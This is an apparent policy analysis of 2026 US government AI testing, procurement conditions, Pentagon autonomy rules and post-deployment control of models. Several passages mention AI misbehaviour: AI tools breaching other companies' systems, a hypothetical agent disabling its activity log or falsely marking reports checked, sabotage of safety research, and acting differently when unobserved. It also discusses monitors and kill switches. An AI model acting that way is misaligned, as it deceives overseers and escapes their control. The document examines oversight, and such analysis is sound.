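The administration finished the framework on time. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on August 3 that a White House official would not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. The next day, White House staff went over the framework with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the preview largely excluded developers of open-source models.

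Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked for the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. It also wants to know which companies take part and what law the framework is based on (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, Protect Democracy, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

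The government did have to list the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list, which covers 60 pages. The framework takes up seven of those pages and is dated July 31. Another 28 records are messages sent to AI companies between June 25 and September 17 that name the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. Officials were therefore clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework, and the program was clearly in use by the fall. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) also states that new models were already going through the review.

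The threshold, the tests, the list of covered models and the scores remain secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical detail should be classified, but argues that the government should publish which kinds of capability make a model covered and what standard of evidence it uses. That seems right, because a developer can't use a sentence such as "the model can break into a hospital network without help" to build a weapon.

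The order calls only for tests of whether a model can break into a network. Even a perfect test of this kind would miss an important danger, so someone also has to find out whether the model would break in when nobody asked it to. Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools breached other companies' systems days before the White House official spoke to Reuters.

### Whether CAISI can block a release or a purchase

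CAISI cannot block a model's release. A developer can decline to sign an agreement, and nothing NIST has published gives CAISI the power to delay a model that does badly in testing. Trump's executive order doesn't add such a power. He wrote that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Other officials have stopped releases anyway. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to suspend exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 and to keep foreign nationals from using them. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled access to both models. CyberScoop attributes the decision to threat reports from private companies and says the hacking abilities in those reports were already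 available in older and Chinese models. Nobody has publicly tied the decision to a CAISI evaluation.

OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only as a "limited preview" on June 26, at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The center says Lutnick's move starkly contradicts the order. The legal contradiction is less clear, because the order only bars using its own section as the basis for a licensing system, and Lutnick used export controls. But the center is right about the effect on developers, who now know that a release can depend on official approval.

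Neither the May announcement nor the June order requires an agency to read CAISI's findings before it buys a model. OMB's civilian rules require agencies to do their own tests for high-impact uses. Some agencies may still ask for CAISI's results, but many of those results are unpublished. The order's provision for sharing the classified assessments covers developers and researchers but does not mention the agencies that buy the models.

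In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House's cyber office was working on a stricter framework, which would require the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments deployed them. Trump's order has no such requirement, but it tells officials to help agencies, rural hospitals and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". A hospital might therefore receive a model because the NSA had found it exceptionally good at hacking, even though no one had checked how it behaves on a hospital network.

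### Whether testing moves responsibility to the tester

A CAISI evaluation doesn't certify that a model is safe or approve it for a particular job, and nothing CAISI has published about the agreements transfers a developer's duties to the government. If an agency uses a model to sort benefit claims and the model wrongly rejects some people, neither the agency nor the developer can excuse the errors by citing a test of the model's knowledge of biology.

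Testing can increase a developer's responsibility, because a company that has been told about a flaw can't plead ignorance. Once CAISI had reported the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, for example, OpenAI could no longer have called the attack unforeseeable, and leaving the flaws open would have been a choice.

CAISI does become answerable for its own work. If it wrongly tells officials that a model can't help with a nerve agent, it should have to explain the mistake. The same applies if it finds a dangerous flaw and fails to warn the agencies already running the model. NIST describes feedback to developers and discussion among government experts, but no duty to alert every government user. GSA's purchasing clause may not fill that gap, because its seven-day notice applies when a change to a model weakens the safeguards, not when a flaw has been there from the start.

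The NSA has taken on more responsibility than CAISI has. Its director decides which models are covered, and the government helps choose who may use them first. If officials approve a bank as a trusted partner and someone there uses the model to attack a competitor, the officials will have to account for their choice. They would also share the blame if they asked a company to hold back a model and then allowed its release despite a danger they knew about. Testing a model doesn't by itself create this kind of responsibility, which comes from control over the release.

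### Why companies cooperate

Supporters of voluntary testing think developers have strong reasons to behave well without a law. A company that releases a new model every few months will face the same testers repeatedly, and if it hides a problem or ignores a warning, officials will trust it less next time. That trust matters more to a company that wants government work, and TechTarget suggests that participation may be an unofficial requirement for firms with federal contracts.

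Cooperation can also get testers things that are hard to compel. A law could order a company to hand over a model, but an unwilling company could withhold the explanations, tools and engineers that make a test useful. Developers give CAISI versions of their models without safeguards, and OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in a day, but a company fighting a regulator in court might have done neither.

The James Madison Institute points out that CAISI already tests models before release without coercive power. It warns that a government able to withhold approval could change its conditions over time, perhaps asking first for safeguards against cyberweapons and later why a model disagrees with federal policy. That fear is more plausible because GSA's clause lets agencies test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

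Critics reply that developers will stop cooperating when a test threatens a valuable launch. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the June order has the structure of a workable system but doesn't make it mandatory. A developer that expects a bad result can choose not to request a test. When CAISI doesn't publish results, customers also can't tell a company with weak safeguards from one with strong safeguards, so neither company gains much from improving. Repeated dealings with officials can still encourage cooperation when results are secret.

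Other critics doubt that the system is voluntary. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the order mandatory in practice as soon as it came out, and the export controls on Anthropic soon made that view more convincing. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also calls the result a de facto licensing system. If these critics are right, the companies' cooperation since June is weak evidence about the role of reputation, because the companies may be cooperating out of fear. In May, before the controls, people at top AI companies told Axios that they were helping the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps".

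CAISI belongs to the department that took Anthropic's models off the market, so a developer that used to report worrying results freely may now fear that reporting one could prevent a launch. It could respond by sending CAISI less information or looking less hard for problems, which would make testing worse. A public law with published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that risk, since companies would at least know which results could stop a release.

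The Federation of American Scientists proposes a smaller change in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, and that no outsider can catch a mistake. It wants the Pentagon to use federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and cleared staff. They depend on the government for money rather than on the developers, so they would be better placed to resist pressure from an AI company than from the agency that sponsors them.

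So far, the evidence supports voluntary testing only for finding security flaws that the developer also wants to fix. OpenAI lost nothing by repairing ChatGPT Agent. There is no public case of a company accepting months of lost sales over a problem CAISI found because of the agreement alone. OpenAI did hold back GPT-5.6, but at the government's request, two weeks after Lutnick had shown what the government could do to a company's models.

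## Whether government customers set alignment or evaluation conditions

CAISI cannot make an agency reject a model, but the agency can choose to reject it. A large customer that won't install a model until it passes a test has real power over the developer. Governments often ask for "reliable" or "trustworthy" AI when they buy, but such a request is a real condition only if it specifies four things: a property of the model, such as how often it invents a source; a measurable threshold for that property; evidence that the supplier does not control; and a consequence for failure, usually that the agency won't install the model.

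An alignment condition of this kind would not be hard to write. An agency could have a government laboratory run a model as an agent on 1,000 simulated tasks and refuse to install it if it switched off its own activity log even once. Choosing the number of tasks is harder, because a model that switched off its log once in 10,000 tasks would usually pass.

The table applies the four tests to the main public rules and agreements. None of them is a complete condition on alignment.

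| Customer and rule | Property | Threshold | Evidence the supplier doesn't control | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's approval of new Claude versions | Security, and performance on prompts that imitate real work | Not public | Yes, from the Pentagon; cloud providers also ran tests | The Pentagon can withhold approval |
| Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 | A weapon behaves as its commander intends | "Sufficient confidence", with no number | Yes, from military testers | No fielding without approval |
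| Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy | Objectivity | Unclear | Unclear | Counts heavily in choosing a supplier |
| NSPM-11, for national security agencies | Reliable, robust, steerable and controllable | None | Testing required, but not by an independent evaluator | Agencies must end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against the policy, unless they waive this for up to a year; none stated for a single failed test |
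| White House rules for high-impact civilian AI | Performance in conditions close to real use | Left to the agency | Yes, from the agency | No use before testing, unless waived |
| GSA's purchasing clause | Accuracy and working safeguards | "Reasonable efforts" on accuracy | Government may test but need not | Suspension or termination |
| GSA's USAi service | Safety and alignment, by one press account | Unclear | Yes, from GSA's testers | Unclear |
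| Britain's agreements with AI companies | None | None | Voluntary tests by a public institute | None |
| Canada's rule on automated decisions | Bias and other risks of the system | None | Expert review of all but the lowest-impact systems | Review comes before launch |
| Australia's policy on government AI | Risks of the use, more than of the model | None | The agency's own assessment | Left to the agency |
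| European Union's AI Act | Severe risks, including loss of control | Largely set by the developer | Partly, from outside evaluators | Fines or limits on sale |

The Pentagon's checks on Claude and its weapons directive come closest to a government customer setting alignment or evaluation conditions. In both cases, military staff gather evidence and can refuse to approve a system, but outsiders can't tell what standard it has to meet.

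### Properties that are easily confused with alignment

Suppose an agency gives an AI agent 500 maintenance reports to check by morning, and the agent marks the last 200 as checked without opening them. A security test wouldn't catch this, because nobody attacked the system. The agent might also pass tests of whether it answers questions about aircraft parts correctly, gives balanced answers about politics and accepts every request. Only a test that included a tempting shortcut would be likely to expose the fault.

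Refusals are harder to classify. A commander could fairly call the refusal of a lawful order an alignment failure, because the model isn't doing what its user intends. But a low refusal rate, like the one in the disputed OpenAI document, is a poor measure of alignment, since a model that does whatever it is told may also obey instructions an enemy has planted in a captured file.

The Pentagon has been clearest about political slant. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the department's approach in *Artificial Intelligence*. It reported that Hegseth's January strategy emphasized "AI model objectivity as a primary procurement criterion" and said that responsible AI should use models free from limits on lawful military use. A developer could reasonably conclude that the Pentagon will judge its model on bias and on refusals. The strategy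 also treated delay as a greater risk than poor alignment.

### The Pentagon's guidance on testing generative models

The Pentagon began working on this problem before it signed its agreements with the four developers. In 2023, a task force on generative AI wrote interim guidance that the department kept internal, according to the news site DefenseScoop. In February 2024, the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, gave Scale AI a one-year contract to build a framework for testing language models. Scale would measure models' performance and write test sets for military tasks, such as organizing the findings of after-action reports (DefenseScoop, 2024). This is the right sort of test for an agency to run, because a general benchmark shows little about how a model handles an after-action report.

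The CDAO also published frameworks for testing AI within larger systems and in realistic operations, which it described as a first step towards more detailed guidance. In December 2024 it announced a toolkit for generative AI in *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). The toolkit, which the CDAO called "a technical resource", takes a project leader through each stage from design to use. It begins with a guide to whether generative AI suits the job and includes 33 tools for risks specific to the technology. It helps a conscientious project leader find problems, but the announcement doesn't specify a score that a model must reach or a point at which someone else can stop the project.

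The Pentagon's CDAO writes guidance, and the military services and defense agencies carry it out. In the summer of 2025, GAO asked ten of these organizations about one AI project each. Four said no requirement for their project matched the department's principles for responsible AI, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four had not identified any operational risks. Seven said they would monitor the system's output continuously after deployment, and the other three didn't know whether they would.

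GAO warned that ten cases can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 projects by February 2026 and probably had more. Some of the ten weren't frontier models, such as software for recognizing targets. Still, several organizations could not point to a requirement or a risk when GAO asked about their own projects.

The office that is supposed to help them, the CDAO's responsible AI division, had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Officials told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. A council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, partly because of competing work on the generative AI toolkit. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council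 a charter and address the staffing problem.

In 2022 the US Department of Defense set itself 64 tasks to put responsible AI into practice, and by April 2026 it had not finished 29 of them. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), a post on the blog Bureaucracy Times, reports the Government Accountability Office's finding that the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office counted completed tasks but had no way to measure whether they were making AI more responsible.

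### What officials have said about testing the four companies' models

After the July 2025 awards, DefenseScoop asked the CDAO what it had done to check that models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI could be trusted for military work. A defense official replied that the department "will assess both the opportunities and risks" of the models as part of the prototype work, and that it was using "risk management practices". The official declined to say more. The words "will assess" suggest that most of the testing for military uses was still to come when the Pentagon chose its suppliers.

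That order is defensible for a prototype, since the Pentagon has to obtain a model before it can try it on military tasks. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the CDAO's predecessor, had no objection to experiments, but he thought the official should have said plainly that the department would work with the companies on testing. Before anyone used the models in operations, he wanted to see the companies' test results and wanted the government to be able to run tests itself.

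He also asked whether the companies had given the Pentagon their model weights, which would let its engineers study the models far more closely. Anthropic said it does not share its weights. It pointed instead to public leaderboards on which Claude did well at resisting manipulation, and to a certificate for its management of AI. Both are reasonable for a seller to cite, but a leaderboard only ranks models against each other, and even the best may be too unreliable to help choose a target.

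Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thought the four models would probably fail the thresholds that the military normally sets for critical systems. She also warned that even routine office work can be dangerous, because small errors in documents can get into intelligence and then affect decisions. As an example of a model going wrong, she cited Grok, which had recently praised Hitler after xAI changed its standing instructions. A test run by a customer the week before would not have predicted that, so a condition on a model's behavior needs to cover changes to its instructions as well as new versions.

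The Pentagon's later tests of each new version of Claude were a real check by a customer. But the district court's account of them doesn't include a passing score, and it's unclear whether the evaluators looked for misbehavior when Claude seemed to be unobserved. The other three developers' models may have gone through the same process. ChatGPT spent months in security testing before it reached GenAI.mil, but that doesn't show it went through that process, because a secure system can still give wrong answers.

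### Cuts to the operational testing office

The Pentagon's independent Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new weapons work before troops depend on them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30, and ended its contractor support within seven days. His memorandum projected savings of $300 million a year. By September the office was back up to 45 positions, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which describes a GAO audit published in June 2026.

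The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later. Not all of the drop was due to the cuts, since some programs had finished testing and others had been canceled or merged. But staff told GAO that they each now covered more programs, often outside their fields. Hegseth also closed the directorate whose work included emerging technologies, while new units for cyber and space grew.

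The loss matters for AI partly because of how the Pentagon buys it. The office's staff warned that the military services could use rapid prototyping to avoid the testing that the law requires for weapons. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programs on one such fast route. The agreements with the four AI companies were also for prototypes, though they used a different kind of contract. It is unclear whether the office has ever overseen a frontier model.

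GAO found a risk but did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would have caught. Hegseth defends the cuts by arguing that troops are in more danger without new equipment than with imperfect equipment. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. That may be right for a drone, since the soldiers using it will soon notice if it fails to fly. An error in a model's summary is much harder to notice, so the argument for skipping independent tests is weaker in that case.

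### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's most demanding public rule on testing AI, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), applies to weapons. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

Both kinds of weapon must go through "rigorous" hardware and software checks and realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Testers have to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". Each weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask for instructions. Engineers also have to confirm that they can quickly reprogram any AI in it. After a software change, the military must test again to make sure the safety features still work.

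Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are autonomous weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against a sudden or massed attack, if they target equipment and an operator can step in. Emil Michael's example of a laser shooting down hundreds of drones over a base seems to fit this second exemption. If so, he could have skipped the senior review for such a weapon, but not the tests, under the rules in force when he complained about Anthropic's terms.

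The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases, but this waiver doesn't cover the section on testing. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could still waive that section, because the board can waive rules that don't come from a statute and the directive is only Pentagon policy.

The directive does well on three of the four tests but falls short on the threshold. It addresses attacks that commanders did not intend, which is close to addressing alignment, though it also covers jamming and malfunctions. Military staff do the testing, and officials can refuse to field the weapon. But testing only has to give "sufficient confidence", and the chance of an unintended attack has to fall to "acceptable levels". The directive tells the Pentagon's research chief to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability but sets none itself. A single threshold would make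 little sense for both a missile interceptor and a drone that hunts tanks, so each program needs its own, and outsiders rarely see them.

All of these duties fall on the Pentagon. A developer has to meet them only if its contract requires it to, as OpenAI's does in part.

### Whether the directive reaches language models

The directive doesn't mention language models, and it applies only to weapon systems. It would therefore cover a model that steers an armed drone but not a chatbot that drafts supply orders.

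Software that helps people choose targets is the difficult case. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign in Iran. If Claude suggests a building, an officer approves it and a pilot drops the bomb, the model is probably planning software and falls outside the directive. Yet the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes systems that cue potential targets to an operator or rank targets already selected. The same model used the same way inside a drone's control system would need rigorous testing, even though the danger to the people in the building is the same.

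CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon system in its own right. The Pentagon would then test the software where many of the errors are likely to arise. This would be expensive, because it would have to repeat tests whenever it changed a model in the chain. A narrower rule could cover only the software that proposes or ranks targets.

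The directive also excludes autonomous "cyberspace capabilities". An AI agent that breaks into an enemy's network and shuts down a power station would not need the tests that a guided missile does. This exclusion mattered less in 2023, when models were bad at hacking. It is now perhaps the largest gap in the directive, since a frontier model could carry out much of such an attack by itself.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US policy does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons. The directive requires human judgment about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of each attack. Officials sometimes describe it as stricter, and one told NOTUS that under it a human operator "has always been in the loop".

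### The update due in September

The Pentagon's deadline for updating the directive under NSPM-11 was September 3, 2026, but no revised version appears to have been published by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have updated the directive without publishing it. By law, the defense secretary must tell the congressional defense committees about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, so a few members of Congress may know more than the public does.

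In a letter about the revision, Senator Ruben Gallego asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego 2026). There is no sign yet that it does either, and it could just as well extend the testing rules to targeting software.

The Pentagon is going ahead with an Autonomous Warfare Command that would use autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the project's leaders issued guidance on December 2, two months after Hegseth proposed the command. Its staff will need to know which tests their weapons have to pass, and the 2023 directive is still the only public source for those requirements.

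### Testing by the General Services Administration

Apart from the optional tests in its purchasing clause, GSA can decide which models to offer on USAi, its own AI service for agencies.

Some evidence suggests that GSA has used its own tests to judge models for USAi. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the agency's testers had found Grok 4 short of the safety and alignment they expected for general use on the service. If the report is correct, a government customer did assess a model's alignment. But GSA had announced a deal five months earlier that let each agency buy Grok for 42 cents, so the testers' finding came too late to be a condition of that sale.

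Agencies could write better conditions if they learned from each other's purchases. In another audit, GAO examined AI buying at GSA and the departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. Officials there said their main difficulties included early testing, continuous evaluation and the wording of requirements. GAO found that the agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, although the White House wants them to share what they know through a site that GSA runs. An agency that worked out how to measure a model's errors on benefit claims might have no easy way to share the method with other agencies.

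### Intelligence agencies and the Energy Department

The last detailed public rule for intelligence agencies was the 2024 framework, since repealed, which prohibited them from using a high-impact system that failed its tests. No public rule has replaced that prohibition.

The Energy Department's tests for nuclear risk under Biden's memorandum measured a model's danger to the public, so passing them would not have shown that the model suited the department's own laboratories. The memorandum did not make the laboratories' purchases depend on the results.

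An intelligence agency may well require every model it runs to pass strict, classified tests, perhaps including tests for deception. The test questions need to stay secret, but the agency could disclose that the requirement exists without revealing anything sensitive.

### Customers outside the United States

Britain has a capable public tester in the AI Security Institute, its counterpart to CAISI, but the government's agreements with AI companies do not make purchases depend on test results. The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. They cover subjects including the use of AI in public services, but neither is legally binding. The institute tests both companies' models under voluntary arrangements, and says that it is not a regulator and does not declare models safe.

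The institute has, however, examined alignment in more depth than CAISI has in its published evaluations. In 2025 its researchers tested whether Claude models would sabotage AI safety research they were asked to help with. A British department could require results like these before buying a model. That would need no new law, and the evidence would come from scientists who don't work for the seller.

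Canada requires review before use under its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies when a system makes or helps to make an administrative decision about someone, such as whether to grant a permit. Before launch, the department must assess the system's likely impact and test it for bias. For all but the lowest-impact systems, it must also have qualified experts review the project, and it must publish at least a summary of their review. This gives outsiders evidence that Americans seldom get about their own government's systems. However, the directive sets no passing score, and it may not cover a general assistant that only drafts letters.

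Australia's policy on AI in government calls for agencies to assess the risks of certain uses, and the country's Digital Transformation Agency offers template contract clauses for buying AI. An agency could use such a contract to set a firm condition. Under the policy, the agency decides how well a model has to perform.

The European Union puts the main duty on developers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce severe risks. A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, lists loss of control over a model among those risks and calls for outside evaluators in many cases. A developer that breaks the law can face a fine or limits on selling its model. These requirements are closer to an alignment condition than any of the purchasing rules, and they apply whoever the customer is, so they protect a small town council as much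 as a ministry. But the developer largely decides what level of risk is acceptable, and the act does not apply to AI used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

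## Who can watch, change or stop a model after it is installed

Most conditions that customers set apply before a model goes into use. After that, someone has to notice when it fails, and someone has to be able to correct it or switch it off. Often only the agency can monitor a model in use, which people can cite as a reason to hold the government alone responsible. Anthropic wants developers to keep part of the responsibility, but it could not see how anyone was using Claude on Pentagon systems.

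A developer can still be responsible for a system it can't monitor, much as a carmaker is responsible for faulty brakes in cars it has already sold. The carmaker hears about the fault from drivers, garages and crash investigators, and then has to recall the car. A developer whose model is used for secret work may get no such reports. It should still be held responsible for a fault that its own tests ought to have caught, but it has a good excuse for misuse it could not detect and for errors that appeared only in classified work.

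### Three places to run a model

An intelligence agency might use a model to summarize field reports, and that model might sometimes confuse two men with similar names. How soon anyone corrects the fault depends partly on where the model runs.

| | Developer's own cloud service | Another company's classified cloud | Isolated network or device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees prompts and answers | The agency, and the developer as far as its contract allows | The agency, and the host or integrator if its contract and clearances allow | The unit using the model |
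| Who updates the filters | The developer, at any time | The host, integrator or agency, unless the developer has negotiated access | Whoever maintains the equipment, by hand |
| Who can replace or withdraw the model | The developer; the agency can stop using it | The host or agency; the developer can only offer a new version | The agency, one copy at a time |
| Who would notice a failure | The developer may see a pattern across customers; the agency can check the facts | The agency, or a contractor that reviews its records | The person using the model, if anyone |

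On its own service, the developer could add a filter the same day to flag summaries containing similar names. It could also withdraw the model, or a government could make it do so, as the Commerce Department in effect did with two of Anthropic's models in June. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the department's letter covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. But even a developer that can read every summary doesn't know who carried out a particular attack, so the agency has to check which summaries are wrong.

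When Claude ran on other companies' classified systems, Anthropic could not see its monitor's risk scores, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not identify anyone else who read them. If nobody read them, even a long run of high scores would have led to no action.

The agency or host can switch off a model on a classified cloud quickly, but learning to work without it takes much longer. In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. At a hearing in late July, a government lawyer said the work would finish by September 30, about four weeks after that deadline, as Parloff (2026) reports in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. (A court had blocked part of the ban for most of that time.)

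An isolated system might be a server on a submarine or a laptop with a small unit in the field. Someone has to carry in each new filter or model, so two units could run different versions for months. An officer who notices that the model has confused a name may have no one to tell until the unit returns to base. The military still has good reason to want such systems, because a distant data center can fail when troops need it. In the first half of 2026, Iranian drone strikes knocked out power to AWS data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. A model on a unit's own computer would not have depended on those data centers.

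### The fear of a remote shutdown

In his March 2026 memorandum, Emil Michael described the danger of a shutdown during an operation and the risk of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. On March 17 he told the district court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter the model or shut it off. In another declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

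The evidence that Anthropic has no such access comes mainly from its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. A supplier has an interest in denying that it has a back door, but the government never rebutted his account, even though the Pentagon and its contractors ran the systems and could have pointed to a hidden connection if they had found one. The government also relied on his description of the Pentagon's testing when that helped its case. An installed copy of Claude also doesn't learn from use, so it can't drift. For these systems, the fear of a remote shutdown was almost certainly mistaken, though it would be reasonable for a model running on a developer's own service.

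The fear of updates is harder to dismiss. At the July hearing, Justice Department lawyer James Harlow argued that the Pentagon can take a rifle apart to check it but can't do that with a frontier model. He said each new version gives the developer another chance to slip in a restriction, according to Parloff's running account. In May, Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar told the D.C. Circuit that without the "headline-grabbing theory" about shutting off the model, the government's case rested only on the fear of updates, Courthouse News reported.

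Judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's side that it didn't really matter whether the court considered the current model or a later one, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In the ruling for the Pentagon, he wrote that the department can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

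Katsas is right that a developer with no power over the installed copy of a model has a great deal of power over the next version. But the Pentagon can keep using the old version while it tests the new one. Judge Rita Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain why those tests would miss a hidden bias. The tests could miss a restriction that takes effect only in rare circumstances, but so could tests of the models that were to replace Claude.

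### What OpenAI says it can see and control

OpenAI says it kept much of the access that Anthropic lacked. Besides running the safety stack, it says it can "independently verify" that no one crosses its limits, and it promises to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop". OpenAI says it stayed out of classified work earlier because its safeguards weren't ready.

Control of the safety stack is the most valuable part of this arrangement, because a company that operates a filter can improve it after a failure. But new software usually needs approval before it goes onto a classified network, and OpenAI hasn't said whether its updates need the Pentagon's consent. Records of what the classifiers caught would probably be secret, so most of the people who train OpenAI's models would never see them.

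The phrase "independently verify" overstates what OpenAI can do. Its checks may be independent of the Pentagon, but OpenAI runs them and could lose a large customer by reporting a breach. It may be able to see the model's answers, but it can't see everything an officer later does with them. A claim that it can detect some violations would be easier to believe. OpenAI has not published how many violations its classifiers miss.

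OpenAI argues that supplying its models only through the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons. This argument depends on keeping the models off edge devices, which are computers on or near the equipment that uses them. It is plausible for a missile that has to react in a fraction of a second, or for a drone flying where the enemy jams radio signals. It is less convincing for a slow drone with a good connection, which could in principle take instructions from a model in a distant data center. The contract and the filters would have to prevent that use.

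In military discussions, a person "in the loop" usually approves an action before it happens. OpenAI's researchers can't do that for every prompt unless very few people use the system. Elsewhere the company says the researchers will "help improve systems over time", which sounds more like maintenance. That would still be useful, because a researcher might recognize that what looks to an officer like a single odd mistake is part of a pattern. But OpenAI hasn't specified how many researchers there are, what they may read or whom they would tell about a violation. No outside body appears to have published a check of any of these claims in the nine months since the company made them.

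### The ban on vendor control

Three months after OpenAI described its safety stack, President Trump issued NSPM-11, which may have superseded part of the arrangement. In section 2(c), he told national security agencies to make sure that neither suppliers nor adversaries are able to block, disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. The phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" directly follows "materially modify".

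A lawyer could read those words as applying only to modifications, in which case a company may never have the power to switch a system off, even with permission. The White House fact sheet supports a looser reading, in which a company may also disable or degrade a system with "prior approval". This reading is more practical, because an agency might want its supplier to shut down a dangerous model.

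Under either reading, the rule covers what a company could do, even if it never does it. Anthropic could not access an installed copy of Claude, so it met that standard better than OpenAI appears to, yet the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and kept OpenAI. Taken literally, the rule would also exclude every commercial host, including AWS and Microsoft, because a host can always turn off its own machines. The Pentagon had announced classified agreements with both companies a month earlier, so officials presumably accept a promise not to act without approval. Trump's memorandum lets agencies use "contractual clauses or other means", but a company forbidden by contract to act would still be able to.

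OpenAI could make its filters comply with the rule in a similar way. The Pentagon could approve in advance what the filters may block, or keep an override for emergencies. Either arrangement would leave OpenAI with less than the "full discretion" over its safety stack that it announced in February. Neither side has publicly explained how the contract now deals with this.

### An urgent safety fix

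Suppose a developer learns from another customer that its model confuses similar names in long documents. The agency's field-report tool runs the same model on a classified cloud. The developer can warn the agency without approval, since a warning doesn't change the system. Within days, it might write a filter that holds back any summary naming a suspect. But the filter would also block correct summaries, so it could count as degrading the system as well as modifying it. Retraining the model might take weeks. Switching the tool off would stop the errors immediately, but it would also stop all the tool's useful work.

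The developer or host probably needs the government's approval under section 2(c) to carry out any of these remedies except the warning. In the public text, Trump named no official to give that approval, set no deadline and created no emergency procedure. The obvious candidate is the official who authorized the tool for the network, but that person may have no authority to interrupt a commander's operation. If five agencies use the model, the developer may need five approvals. Agencies could solve much of this in their contracts by naming someone who is always on call and listing the changes that person may approve by phone.

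The delay also depends on where the model runs. The developer could install the filter on its own service within minutes of getting approval, but someone would still have to reach every copy on isolated equipment.

Requiring approval is sensible because a hurried fix can also do harm. A filter that suddenly withholds every name could stop a rescue team from identifying a kidnapper. Unlike the agency, the developer usually doesn't know which operations are under way.

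If officers arrest the wrong man during the delay, responsibility depends on who knew about the fault and what they could have done. A developer that knew and kept quiet should answer for that. If it told the integrator, the integrator should answer for any failure to pass the warning on. Once the agency has a clear warning, the official who leaves the tool running is responsible for that choice, even if a proper fix is weeks away. The official could switch the tool off, or order officers to check every name against the original report. If nobody reads the warning because nobody has the job of dealing with it, the head of the agency should answer for not assigning it.

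The developer remains responsible for the fault, and for a fix that comes late or doesn't work. But if the developer offers a good fix and the government refuses to install it, the government takes on most of the responsibility for what follows.

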